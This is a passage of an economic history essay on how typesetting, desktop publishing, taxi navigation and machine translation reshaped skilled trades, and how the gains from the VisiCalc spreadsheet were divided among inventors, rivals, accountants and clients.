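In 1890, a newspaper compositor picked metal letters out of a case one at a time and spaced each line to fill the column exactly. The Linotype machine cast a whole line of type from a keyboard, so compositors no longer had to pick out the letters by hand. Melbourne's daily papers began installing it in 1895. According to the Old Treasury Building, a museum in the city, an operator could set 16,000 letters an hour, and two of the papers discharged over two-thirds of their composing staff.

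The remaining men were well paid. In 1926 Linotype operators at the Melbourne *Herald* averaged £12 to £14 a week, about three times the basic wage for men. Their pay stayed high partly because they still had to judge where to break a word and how to space a line, and partly because the unions insisted that only men who had served a printing apprenticeship could run the machines. This rule kept out women, among others.

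From the 1960s, computers set the line breaks, and photosetting machines put the text on film or photographic paper. Workers then cut up the strips and pasted them into pages. *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft* (Wallace and Kalleberg, 1982) found that skill levels among American printers fell between 1931 and 1978, before desktop typesetting existed, and that the main cause was the move to more mechanized methods.

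### Strikes and lifetime jobs

The printers' union in New York, known as Big Six, resisted longer than most. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) recounts how newspapers paid union members to reset advertisements that had arrived already set, and then to melt down the result. After a 114-day strike in 1962 and 1963, the newspapers bargained away their right to introduce new forms of automation.

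The *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer in the 1960s, and the union demanded half the wage savings. The owner, Dorothy Schiff, refused and got rid of the computer, according to TIME's *Unions*. The journalists' union was almost as worried as the publishers, because reporters would lose their jobs too if more papers closed.

The union had power because newspapers could not print without its members. In 1973 its leader, Bertram Powers, went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice and asked a salesman whether the new photosetting equipment was any good. The salesman told him it was good enough to make union printers irrelevant. When Powers's members struck the *Daily News* in May 1974, the paper still printed two million copies a day, according to History of Information.

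Powers still won good terms for accepting automation. The *New York Times* promised lifetime employment to hundreds of printers, and in return the *Times* and the *Daily News* could automate completely. The members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, TIME's *The Press* reported. The *Washington Post*, which employed about 1,000 printers, signed a similar guarantee the same year, according to APWU (2003), the American postal workers' union. These contracts protected the printers' jobs and let the craft die out as they retired.

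British newspaper printers lost their jobs far more abruptly. Rupert Murdoch's News International, which published *The Times* and the *Sun*, secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping. On 24 January 1986 about 5,500 employees went on strike, and the company dismissed them. *The Wapping Dispute*, an account by the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, says that 670 new printers did the work of 6,800 people. The strikers gave up after 54 weeks, during which the police made 1,262 arrests.

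Technology doesn't account for all of the 90 percent drop from 6,800 to 670. The unions had controlled how many people worked each shift and who did which task, so the old figure included jobs that employers would otherwise have cut years earlier. The strikers included clerks, machine-room staff and some journalists as well as typesetters. *Fatally Divided* (Blissett, 2016) describes how many other newspapers afterward stopped recognizing the print unions, which lost most of their control over how printing was done. Fleet Street's other owners could then introduce the same equipment without as large a fight.

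### Typesetting at a desk

By 1985 a small office could set its own type. Apple's LaserWriter, a laser printer, used PostScript, Adobe's language for describing a page to a printer. With a layout program such as PageMaker, a user could arrange text and pictures on a screen and print a page that looked much the same. At 300 dots an inch the type was rougher than a professional typesetter's, but it was good enough for a newsletter, and the same file could be printed on a better machine for a magazine.

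Designers used to decide how a page should look and then pay someone else to set the type. Desktop publishing let them set it themselves. One writer recalls in PIworld, a printing trade publication, that a New York advertising agency saved $100,000 on typesetting in its first year of desktop publishing. Agencies and their clients were the obvious winners, along with Apple, Adobe and the designers who took over the work.

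Bessen writes in an article for the IMF (2015) that desktop publishing meant fewer typographers but more graphic designers. Counting only the designers would miss the typographers' losses. In a piece for the Japanese research institute RIETI, he explains that designers with computers became more productive than typesetters, so employers moved the work to them. This pattern seems to be common. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) found that, among American occupations since 1980, those using computers grew faster than others, partly by taking work from other occupations.

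### The short life of the desktop publisher

For a while the new software also created an occupation. Companies that wanted brochures and newsletters hired people who knew the programs, and government statisticians began to count "desktop publishing specialists". *Occupational employment projections to 2008* (Braddock, 1999) gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections for more than 500 occupations. The Bureau expected the number of typesetting machine operators to fall from 13,000 to 5,000, the largest percentage loss on the list. It expected the number of desktop publishers to grow from 26,000 to 44,000, the fifth-fastest rise, behind four computer occupations.

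The first forecast, about the old craft, was correct in direction. The Bureau's later counts show that the second was badly wrong.

| Year | Desktop publishers in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 26,000 |
| 2002 | 34,280 |
| 2006 | 32,000 |
| 2010 | 22,600 |
| 2020 | 8,200 |
| 2025 | 4,600 |
| 2035 (projected) | 4,000 |

The 2002 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, which leaves out the self-employed, so the true peak was probably a little higher. By 2008 the bureau expected little or no growth. Its *Desktop Publishers* page with the 2010 count forecast a 15 percent decline over the next decade, but the number of desktop publishers fell by almost two-thirds. Each time, the bureau explained that workers in other occupations, such as designers and editors, were taking over the work, and it added that organizations were printing less.

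Desktop publishers could sell their skill only while the programs were awkward enough that most office workers avoided them. Once designers and editors could do layout themselves, employers had little reason to hire someone just for that. The median desktop publisher earned $31,620 in 2002 and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers* page of August 2026, $55,290 in 2025, which is almost no change after inflation. Those who remain earn about 8 percent more than the median American worker, so the decline was almost entirely in the number of jobs rather than in pay.

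### London's streets and the map on the phone

Since 1865 London has required its taxi drivers to pass an examination called the Knowledge. Candidates learn 320 routes through the middle of the city, about 25,000 streets and the landmarks along them. An examiner names two places, and the candidate must recite the best route between them. Most people take three or four years to pass. In return, only licensed taxis may pick up passengers who hail them in the street. Private hire cars, or minicabs, can carry only passengers who have booked, and their drivers don't take the Knowledge.

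Satellite navigation did the task that taxi drivers were examined on. By the late 2000s a driver could buy a cheap device that worked out a route and announced each turn, and phones soon did the same for free. Anyone who could drive could then find an address in an unfamiliar district, although a good taxi driver might still be faster in heavy traffic.

The Knowledge didn't lose its value as soon as cheap navigation arrived. London had roughly 25,000 licensed taxi drivers before then and about as many in 2012, because minicab drivers still couldn't pick up passengers who hailed them on the street, however good their maps were. Uber began operating in London that year, and its app made booking a minicab nearly as quick as hailing a taxi. Taxi drivers kept their legal monopoly on street hails, but passengers had less need to hail a taxi, and the number of minicab drivers rose from about 65,000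 in 2013 to well over 100,000 in 2017.

London's drivers faced changes in navigation, booking and the number of competitors at nearly the same time. American cities help to separate the effects, since most had nothing like the Knowledge and taxi fares there stayed up mainly because the city limited the number of cabs. Economists call the extra income from such limits a rent, meaning money above what is needed to keep someone in a line of work. Much of it went to the owners of the permits rather than to the drivers who leased their cabs. Uber's drivers worked outside these limits, often before any city or state had agreed to it.

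Uber, like dial telephones, reached different American cities at different times. *Drivers of disruption* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) found that the earnings of existing taxi drivers fell by about 10 percent relative to drivers in cities without Uber. Phones with maps were on sale in both groups of cities, so the comparison largely cancels out the effect of navigation alone, and the 10 percent measures the effect of the app and the extra drivers it brought in. Uber probably couldn't have recruited so many beginners if they had needed to know the streets, but this comparison can't test that.

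An earlier version of the research, *Drivers of Disruption* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017), covers the number of drivers as well as their pay. It found no loss of jobs at taxi firms, where employment if anything grew. The number of self-employed drivers in a city rose by almost 50 percent after Uber arrived, according to the Oxford Martin School (2017), where the research was done. The statistics don't separate Uber drivers from self-employed taxi drivers, so Uber drivers must account for a good part of that rise. Inventory clerks' pay also fell while their numbers grew.

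Hall and Krueger (2015), in *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners*, found that Uber's drivers resembled the general workforce in age and education more than they resembled taxi drivers. Many valued being able to choose their hours, and driving a few hours a week paid about as much per hour as driving full-time. Hall worked for Uber, but the finding about the drivers' backgrounds is easy to believe, since the work no longer required special training.

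It is much less clear whether Uber drivers earned more than taxi drivers. Supporters of Uber pointed to a chart in which its drivers came out ahead, but Current Affairs' *Maybe Taxi Drivers Don’t Hate Progress* (2018) objected that the chart ignored what Uber drivers spend on fuel, repairs, insurance and the car itself. The objection is serious. Suppose an Uber driver takes in $20 an hour and drives 20 miles in that time, including trips to pickups. At 30 cents a mile, the car costs $6, leaving $14. A taxi driver who earns $15 an hour in a car that somebody else maintains is better off, but the chart would show the opposite.

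Passengers got shorter waits and often lower fares, Uber got a business, and people who wanted to drive for a few hours a week got a job they could start almost at once. The London drivers who had spent three or four years learning the Knowledge lost part of the return on that training. The American estimates don't measure how much they lost, because the American drivers never had that skill.

### Translators before ChatGPT

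A professional translator knows two languages well, and usually also a subject such as law or medicine, and can translate a contract so that it has the same effect in both languages. Translators had used software for a long time without losing much by it. Programs called translation memories store each sentence a translator finishes with its original, and suggest the old translation when a similar sentence comes up. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) points out that these stores were also ready-made training data, since each entry matched a sentence with an expert's translation. Today's language models learned from other kinds of text too, but researchers first developed and tested the Transformer, the design these models use, on translation.

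Google Translate appeared in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010, but the number of translators did not fall soon afterwards. The OECD reports that the number of language professionals in the United States almost tripled over twenty years, and that better machine translation did not replace their work between 2015 and 2019. It also notes a growing worry that translators would spend their time correcting machine output for less money.

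Translators' jobs could still have grown more slowly than they would have without Google Translate. In 2025 the Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey tested this by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States. The number of translators grew less where people took up the app faster. In an essay for the foundation Convoco, Frey puts the difference at about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023. These jobs were never created, rather than lost, so a chart of total employment would not show them.

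Interest in Google Translate could rise in a city for reasons that also affect translators, such as a change in immigration. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, which isolates the part of the difference in use that comes from something unrelated to local demand for translators. They also ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation where machine translation should have no effect to check that none appeared. The results held up. Employers in places with heavy use also advertised fewer jobs that asked for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German, so the effect reached bilingual staff who were not translators. Frey adds that the decline was milder in information technology and engineering.

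The official counts combine translators, who work with written text, and interpreters, who translate speech. A hospital can't easily replace a bedside interpreter with a web page, so steady demand for interpreting may hide a worse record for translators.

### Half the rate to correct a draft

Large language models seem to have turned slow growth into decline for translators. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared translators on an online freelance platform with similar freelancers in construction design, whose work ChatGPT could not do. After ChatGPT's release, the translators took on fewer jobs, and their earnings from translation fell by 29.7 percent relative to the designers. That figure is probably too high for the profession as a whole, because these freelancers sold small pieces of work to strangers, who can switch to a free tool more easily than a law firm can.

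Broader American data have since shown the same trend. Translators' share of all US employment is down almost 20 percent from its peak, and their typical pay is below the economy-wide average for the first time, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026). Those data cover only employees, but new translation projects on the large online marketplaces also fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. In a British survey of 787 members of a trade body, cited by *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), 36 percent of translators said they had lost work to AI. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, but the other sources also show a decline.

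Many translators who still have work now do post-editing, in which an agency that connects clients with freelancers produces a draft by machine and pays the translator to correct it. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 for each minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator who needed ten minutes for each minute of video would have earned $30 an hour at the old rate, and would have to finish in three minutes to earn the same at the new one. A translator of legal and financial texts said that agencies in her field had cut the rate per word by about half.

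The agencies assume that correcting is much quicker than translating. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, disagrees. He called correcting "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because a careful corrector has to read the original and the draft side by side and question both. Careful work takes longer, but the rate rewards speed. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and less skilled people take their place. The theory of expertise would predict this, since someone who could never have written a good translation may be able to repair a fair one.

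Under the theory, though, the number of people in such a job should grow, as it did among inventory clerks, but the number of translators is falling. One likely reason is that some companies are satisfied with the machine's output and have stopped paying for corrections as well. For those texts, translators have no part of the task left to do, like telephone operators after dial telephones arrived.

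*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a market splitting in two, in which the cheaper kinds of translation are under threat while jobs for linguists in language technology are doing quite well. It attributes the damage more to how companies have organized the work than to machine translation itself. Some platforms impose poorly paid post-editing without negotiation and use software to assign jobs and grade the results. This is a fair explanation of low pay among people who still have work, but it explains less about the clients who no longer hire anybody.

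Machine translation has benefited exporters and everyone who needs to read something in a foreign language, mostly for free. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) estimates that if machine translation quickly removed half of the remaining language barrier between two markets, trade between them would rise by about 16 percent. This rough estimate is based on the extra trade between countries that share a language, but such countries often share a colonial past, which may account for some of that trade. Frey expects small firms in cities like Nairobi and Dhaka to benefit because they could bid for foreign contracts in languages nobody on their staff speaks.

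Frey reports that the American translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. But consumer prices rose by about 18 percent in those years, so revenue fell by roughly 6 percent in real terms.

### Set beside accounting

| | Typesetting | Taxi driving | Translation | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that software took over | Spacing lines, then making up whole pages | Finding the route, then finding the passenger | The first draft, and sometimes the whole text | Adding up and recalculating |
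| Who can do the rest | Designers, editors, office staff | Almost anyone who can drive | Less experienced linguists, or nobody is needed | Accountants, and for some of it analysts and managers |
| How demand responded | More design work, which went to designers | More drivers, at lower pay | Far more translation, mostly free, with paid revenue down slightly after inflation | More questions for accountants and analysts, with accountants' jobs growing no faster than employment overall |
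| Legal protection that remained | None in law; union contracts covered printers already employed | In London, the sole right to street hails; in many US cities, a limit on taxis but not on ride-hailing cars | Little, apart from court work and official documents in some countries | Only licensed accountants may sign standard reports, and public companies must buy audits |

Cheaper work seems to have brought in more customers for all four crafts, so demand doesn't distinguish accounting from the other three. More demand creates jobs for a craft's existing workers only if they are the ones who do the extra work. An advertising agency that wanted more layouts after 1985 gave the work to its own designers, and a traveller who took more rides after 2012 often rode with someone who had been driving for a month.

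The legal protections differ in strength. London taxi drivers have the sole right to sell one kind of ride, but passengers can choose another kind. The New York printers' guarantee bound the newspapers that signed it and lapsed as the printers retired. Auditors are better protected because public companies can't legally choose a substitute.

Accountants' work for small private firms has little such protection, and depends on what the spreadsheet can't do. But a tool doesn't have to match an expert to take the expert's customers. Google Translate made many mistakes in 2010, when growth in translators' jobs slowed, and the first laser printers produced type well below a compositor's standard. Many customers had been paying for more quality than they needed because nothing cheaper was available.

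## Who received the gains from the spreadsheet?

Don Jackson, the Cincinnati accountant, needed 15 minutes with a spreadsheet for work that had taken him 20 hours on paper. If his time was worth $20 an hour, each job saved $395, and nine jobs paid for a $3,000 computer and a $200 copy of VisiCalc. Savings like this probably make up most of the spreadsheet's surplus, which is the total gain to its makers, its users, their employers and the final customers.

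Some of the users' gains don't count toward the surplus because other people lost the same amount. When the property investor Dick York found that a higher rent would reduce his total payment, his landlord lost what York gained. Levy imagined an executive who uses a spreadsheet to calculate the effect of dropping the company's pension plan and sees a huge gain, which would come from the employees. Spreadsheets made such transfers easier to find, but Levy's examples don't show the total amount transferred.

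### Forty-three dollars a copy

Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston's company, Software Arts, wrote VisiCalc, and Personal Software published it. At the Computer History Museum's 2004 workshop, Bricklin described how the two sides set the royalty over a restaurant meal. They assumed a price of about $35, the price of a business calculator, subtracted the publisher's costs and split the remaining profit. Software Arts' share came to 35.7 percent of the publisher's revenue, and the percentage stayed the same when the price went up.

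This was a good deal for the inventors. Fylstra (2004), in *The Creation and Destruction of VisiCalc*, puts the usual royalty in software publishing at 10 to 15 percent. Dan Fylstra founded Personal Software, later renamed VisiCorp, so he has a reason to stress how much he paid, but Bricklin gives the same percentage. In 1984 computer stores bought VisiCalc from VisiCorp for $120 and sold it for $200. The table shows how the money from one copy was divided, assuming that VisiCorp's profit margin on VisiCalc was the same as on all its products together, about 17.5 percent of revenue.

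| Who received it | Share of a $200 copy |
|---|---|
| Computer store | $80 |
| VisiCorp, for disks, manuals, advertising and staff | $56 |
| Software Arts, as royalty | $43 |
| VisiCorp, as profit before tax | $21 |

At the peak, Software Arts received about $1 million a month, roughly as much as VisiCorp's entire profit before tax. The inventors therefore kept little of the spreadsheet's value because their income lasted only a few years, not because their publisher took too much. Other companies went on selling spreadsheets for decades.

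### The missing patent

Those companies could legally sell a grid that recalculated itself. Bricklin (1999), in *Patenting VisiCalc*, explains that in 1979 most people regarded programs as mathematics, which nobody could patent. The publisher hired a patent attorney, who gave an application a one-in-ten chance, even if it described the program as a machine. Applying would have cost $10,000, so the expected cost of a patent would have been $100,000. Software Arts was also borrowing to buy a $50,000 computer, and nobody yet knew how much the spreadsheet would be worth.

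In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Diehr* that an invention doesn't become unpatentable just because it uses a computer program. Software patents slowly became routine after that. But inventors have only a limited time to apply after first showing an invention in public, and the deadline for VisiCalc had passed.

Rene Pardo and Remy Landau eventually won a patent on part of a spreadsheet, a method of calculating each cell after the cells it depends on, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Computer Ethics, Spring 2011* (2011). They applied in 1971, and the patent office at first refused because it considered the method an algorithm.

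Bricklin told the workshop that he would have enforced a patent and that there would then have been no Excel or Lotus 1-2-3. This is probably too strong. Rivals could have challenged it by citing Pardo and Landau's application, or Richard Mattessich's budget program of 1964, as earlier versions of the idea. The workshop's moderator, Oscar Schachter, added that courts threw out most of the patents that reached them. Rivals could also have paid for a licence. Levy expected Americans to spend more than $250 million on spreadsheet programs in 1984. A 5 percent royalty on $250 million would have been $12.5 million, about what Software Arts earned from VisiCalc in a year at its peak.

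Spreadsheet users would have borne much of that cost, and they might have had worse programs too. Techdirt's *What If VisiCalc Had Been Patented?* (2005) reports Bricklin's reply to a critic who thought the lack of a patent had slowed innovation by letting everyone copy VisiCalc. Bricklin said that plenty of people had tried to replace the spreadsheet with something completely different and none of their systems had caught on, while Lotus and Microsoft had greatly improved the original idea.

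### Why the imitators won

In a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece proposed a theory of why inventors so often lose to the companies that copy them. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, starts with how hard an invention is to copy. Coca-Cola's secret formula is well protected, but anyone can use a published mathematical method. When copying is easy, companies try different designs until customers settle on one. The companies then compete mainly on price, and the profit goes to whoever controls the complementary assets, the other things needed to make money from the invention, such as factories, a sales force or repair staff.

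Teece's main example is the CAT scanner. The British company EMI invented it and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI wasn't equipped to provide. General Electric and another medical supplier, Technicare, already had sales and service staff that hospitals trusted, and both copied the scanner's main features. EMI had lost its lead by 1978. In 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, the company's troubles forced it to accept a takeover.

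VisiCalc fits this account well. It was easy to imitate, and customers settled on its grid almost immediately, so profits depended on reaching buyers and keeping the program up to date. Teece quotes someone in the industry: "The point of distribution is where the profit and the power are". Shelf space in computer stores was especially valuable because most buyers needed a computer and advice along with the program.

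Software Arts had no sales force, so it relied on VisiCorp's contacts with the stores. Teece warns that such contracts are risky when the invention is easy to copy, because the partner may become a competitor. In this case the competitor was a former VisiCorp employee, Mitch Kapor, who had managed VisiCalc there and had the lists of features that customers were asking for. After VisiCorp bought out his rights to two programs he had written, he started Lotus. Edward Esber, a former VisiCorp executive, recalls that colleagues had warned the company's president against a contract that would let Kapor write a program combining a spreadsheet with graphics.

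By then VisiCalc badly needed improvement. The IBM PC version had much the same features as the original Apple version and could use only a quarter of the machine's memory. Fylstra says that Software Arts had more than 100 employees, but a VisiCorp manager who visited met only two or three junior engineers working on VisiCalc. Lotus 1-2-3 could open VisiCalc's files and accepted most of its commands, so users could switch without starting again. Lotus also had several million dollars from investors and spent heavily on winning over the stores that sold VisiCalc.

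VisiCorp and Software Arts were meanwhile fighting each other in court. VisiCorp sued in September 1983 over the missing improvements, after hearing that Software Arts was planning its own lawsuit. Bricklin later denied that there was such a plan. Software Arts then announced that it was breaking the contract and advertised VisiCalc to the public for $99. Stores were paying $120 a copy, so many dropped it and sold Lotus 1-2-3 instead. Lotus bought Software Arts' assets in 1985 and stopped selling VisiCalc.

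Fylstra blames Software Arts for much of this. Esber, in a reply published with Fylstra's account, calls the quarrel a symptom and blames the managers whom VisiCorp's investors had brought in. Both men worked for the publisher, and neither account gives Software Arts' side. Even without the quarrel, VisiCalc would probably have lost its lead, because Lotus had a better program and more money to market it.

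Kapor's shares were worth more than $75 million after Lotus went public in 1983, less than a year after its first sale. Lotus lost the market in turn when users moved from typed commands to Windows. Microsoft, which owned Windows, released a version of Excel for it in 1987. Lotus had put much of its effort into OS/2, a rival operating system, and had no Windows version of 1-2-3 until 1991. Microsoft also sold Excel in a bundle with its word processor. Excel was a good program too, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from Windows.

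Microsoft also paid more attention than its rivals to upgrades, the new versions it sold to people who already owned the old one. Bricklin recalled that other software firms laughed at Microsoft for this, but upgrades became the main source of income once nearly everyone who needed a spreadsheet had one.

### The right to copy a menu

A company that couldn't stop others from selling spreadsheets could still try to keep its own customers from leaving. Lotus 1-2-3 had 469 commands in more than 50 menus, and users could store a series of commands as a "macro" and run it with one keystroke. A firm with years of macros would have had to rewrite them to switch to a program with different commands. If that took 40 hours at $20 an hour, the firm would gain from switching only if the new program was more than $800 cheaper, or better by that much.

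The software company Borland removed this obstacle in 1987. It wrote its own code for its spreadsheet, Quattro, but offered an alternative set of menus with Lotus's words in Lotus's order, so that Lotus users could keep their habits and macros. Lotus, whose program had accepted most of VisiCalc's commands, sued in 1990 for breach of copyright. According to Brown's *Copyright Ruling Against Borland Overturned*, Lotus claimed $300 million, enough to threaten Borland with ruin.

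The trial judge sided with Lotus. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself, and he reasoned that Lotus had chosen among millions of possible menus. Lotus could have used "Clone" or "Ditto" instead of "Copy", and "Exit" instead of "Quit".

In March 1995 a federal appeals court reversed the decision. In *Lotus Development Corporation v. Borland International, Inc.*, Judge Stahl (1995) wrote that the menus were a "method of operation", which American copyright law expressly leaves unprotected. He compared them to the buttons on a video recorder, where nobody can own the arrangement of "Play" and "Stop" even though the maker could have chosen other labels. He also thought it absurd to make people learn a new way to print in every program, or lose the use of macros they had written.

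The principle behind this ruling came from a bookkeeping dispute, *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court decided that someone who published a book explaining his accounting system could stop people from copying the book but not from using the system. Borland gave the appeals court a video in which Selden's paper forms turned into the screen of Lotus 1-2-3. The judges thought the two cases were less alike than Borland claimed, since Lotus wasn't claiming rights to the spreadsheet grid, but they relied on the same principle.

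The Supreme Court split four to four in January 1996, which left the appeals court's ruling in place without making it binding nationwide. No other federal appeals court has adopted it, according to the Mass Law Blog. *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that the software industry nevertheless behaved as if programmers were free to copy such interfaces. The question came up again when Oracle sued Google for copying parts of the Java programming system. In 2021 the Supreme Court found for Google by six votes to two because it considered this particular copying "fair use". The law firm Nixon Peabody (2021) points out that the court avoided deciding whether copyright covers such material at all.

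Borland's victory came too late to help its spreadsheet, which it had sold to the software company Novell in 1994. The ruling helped users, who could move to a competing program without giving up their own work, and Microsoft and other rivals that wanted Lotus's customers.

### What innovators usually keep

The inventors of VisiCalc kept little of the value they created, which is not unusual. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations create.

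When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it keeps the whole saving as profit if its price stays the same. If rivals copy the method immediately, the price falls by the full saving and profits do not change. Nordhaus compared productivity with profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate where the economy lay between these extremes. He concluded that innovators keep about 7 percent of the saving at first, and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year.

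Suppose an innovation saves $100 every year. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After ten years, the innovator has collected about $31 of a total saving of $1,000, and after twenty years about $35 of $2,000. Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2 percent also gives less weight to savings in the distant future.

Nordhaus's estimate is an average for a whole economy, and the gains from individual innovations vary widely. A drug with a strong patent, for example, earns its maker far more than an easily copied idea. The estimate also depends on how much productivity growth came from deliberate innovation and on how quickly profits fade, which Nordhaus partly had to judge. It covers only profits, so it leaves out any higher salaries that innovators' employees received. It also leaves out gains that don't appear in productivity statistics, such as a better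 decision about a lease.

A rough calculation gives a similar share for VisiCalc. Levy put its sales at over 700,000 copies by 1984. At a royalty of $43 a copy, Software Arts would have earned about $30 million, though royalties differed for copies sold at other prices or through computer makers. If the average buyer saved 100 hours worth $20 each, users gained $1.4 billion, and Software Arts received about 2 percent of that. The 100 hours is a guess, and with 50 hours the share would double to about 4 percent. Microsoft's profits from Excel have faded much more slowly than the average Nordhaus found, because Microsoft owned the complementary assets.

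### The fee for a twenty-hour job

Software firms kept some of the surplus, but the much larger part went first to the people who used the program. How long an accountant kept this gain depended on what clients knew.

If a job takes an accountant twenty hours by pencil at $20 an hour, the client pays $400. With a spreadsheet it takes him 15 minutes, or $5 of his time. Spreading the $3,200 for the computer and program over 200 jobs adds $16, so the whole job costs him $21. Any fee above $21 is what economists call rent, like the extra income from a taxi permit.

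| | Client pays | Accountant's rent | Client's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client still expects twenty hours of work | $400 | $379 | $0 |
| One rival offers half the price | $200 | $179 | $200 |
| Several rivals compete | $50 | $29 | $350 |
| Price falls to cost | $21 | $0 | $379 |

The gain is $379 in every row, and competition only moves it from the accountant to the client. An accountant with 45 clients, each needing one such job a year, would at first have earned the same income in about 890 fewer hours. The accountant in Levy's article who held back a finished rush job was protecting a rent like this, because a client who received it the same afternoon might have asked why it cost so much.

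Secrecy of this kind couldn't last once clients and rivals had spreadsheets too. Levy describes the disbelief of bosses and co-workers as dating from "two or three years ago", which suggests that it faded quickly. But he gives no fees, so how fast prices fell can only be inferred. They can't have fallen to $21, because an accountant still had to set up the formulas, understand the client's business and explain the result, and clients kept paying for that work.

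At first, who got the gain depended on how the accountant charged. Under a fixed fee agreed before the work begins, as in the table, the accountant keeps any time he saves until the client renegotiates or a rival undercuts him. Under honest hourly billing, the client gets nearly all of the gain, because the accountant bills $5 instead of $400 and would need 80 such jobs to earn what one used to bring in. He could raise his hourly rate, but a client used to paying $20 will resist paying hundreds. Hourly billing therefore gives an accountant little reason to work faster unless he has other clients waiting. Many accountants probably did, because so many questions had been too expensive to ask.

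A salaried accountant earns the same that week whether a job takes twenty hours or fifteen minutes. His employer gains the time saved and can use it to do more analysis or to employ fewer people. The accountant earns more only if his employer promotes him or another firm would pay more for someone who knows spreadsheets, and firms stop offering more once every applicant knows them. He can also take the saved time off, as Levy's accountant did, as long as nobody notices.

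Employers may also lose their gain to competition. If every insurance company can do its forecasts with fewer people, one that cuts its premiums takes customers from the rest. Business owners who did their own sums, as York did, had no fee to negotiate and kept the whole saving. Clients and small business owners therefore probably gained more from the spreadsheet in the long run than accountants did, although no data on fees from those years confirm this.

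### Finance and the takeover boom

Pay in finance began to pull away from pay in other industries just as spreadsheets arrived, so finance looks like the biggest winner, though the timing alone doesn't show that spreadsheets caused the rise. In *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, Philippon and Reshef (2012) found that the average worker in finance earned about the same in 1980 as the average worker elsewhere in the private sector. By 2006 people in finance earned 50 percent more than others with similar education, and for chief executives the difference was 250 percent. They attribute 15 to 25 percent of the growth in American wage inequality since 1980 to finance.

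Spreadsheets suited the work of planning takeovers. According to Levy, Bricklin was trying to project the results of a company takeover when he thought of VisiCalc. Suppose a buyer considers a factory priced at $12 million that earns $2 million a year before interest, and borrows $10 million of the price. At 15 percent interest, $500,000 a year is left over, a return of 25 percent on the buyer's own $2 million. At 18 percent interest, the return is 10 percent, and at 20 percent it is zero. A buyer with a spreadsheet could test a hundred combinations of price, debt and interest in an afternoon, and then do the same for the next factory.

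Levy called spreadsheets "a prime tool of takeover architects", but he supports this with stories rather than figures. In one, the Boston accountant Allen Sneider built a detailed model for a client who was thinking of paying $12 million for an artificial-turf factory. The client decided against it and went into business selling spreadsheet templates, and the factory's employees bought the factory. In another, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in August 1984, a Texas oil and gas company lost millions of dollars on an acquisition because of errors in a spreadsheet model, and fired several executives. These cases show that dealmakers used spreadsheets, but not that spreadsheets caused more takeovers or made them more profitable.

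Finance paid much better than other industries from 1909 to the early 1930s, long before electronic computers, which casts doubt on the idea that computers explain its high pay. The advantage disappeared after the 1930s, when new laws limited what banks could do, and returned as governments removed those limits from the 1980s onwards. Philippon and Reshef measured these restrictions with an index of four kinds of rule, including limits on interest rates and the separation of ordinary banking from investment banking. Pay and education in finance moved closely with the index, and Philippon and Reshef gave information technology a smaller role. In *Wages and Human Capital in Finance*, Boustanifar, Grant and Reshef (2014) studied a group of developed countries between 1970 and 2005 and found no reliable or causal effect of spending on information technology.

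These studies can't rule out the spreadsheet as a cause of higher pay in finance, because they measure technology by the share of an industry's capital made up of computers and software. A $500 copy of Lotus 1-2-3 would barely change that share, however much a banker earned with it. The timing is also inconclusive, because the gap in pay between finance workers and others with similar education opened only after 1990, a decade after VisiCalc.

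Part of the higher pay also made up for risk. Earnings in finance had become less predictable, and Philippon and Reshef estimate that this explains about half of the increase in the premium. An earlier version of their paper, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (2009), put rents at 30 to 50 percent of the pay gap between finance and the rest of the private sector. Lindley and McIntosh also favour rents as an explanation in their research on Britain, described in Equitable Growth's *Financing the rise in income inequality*. They argue that deregulation let financial firms make excessive profits, which the firms shared with staff at every level.

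A dentist could buy the same spreadsheet as an investment bank for the same price. If bankers gained more from it, it was because banks had something dentists didn't, such as clients with billions of dollars to invest and, after deregulation, permission to sell them more complicated products.

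## What is AI doing to accountants and other professionals now?

The spreadsheet recalculated a budget in seconds, but somebody still had to write the formulas. AI programs now write them too. Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, tested an Excel add-in that runs on Anthropic's language model, Claude, and comes with a $200-a-year subscription. In spring 2026 they gave it five business problems from MBA teaching, each written as prose with the figures in the text, and asked in a sentence or two for a full analysis in Excel.

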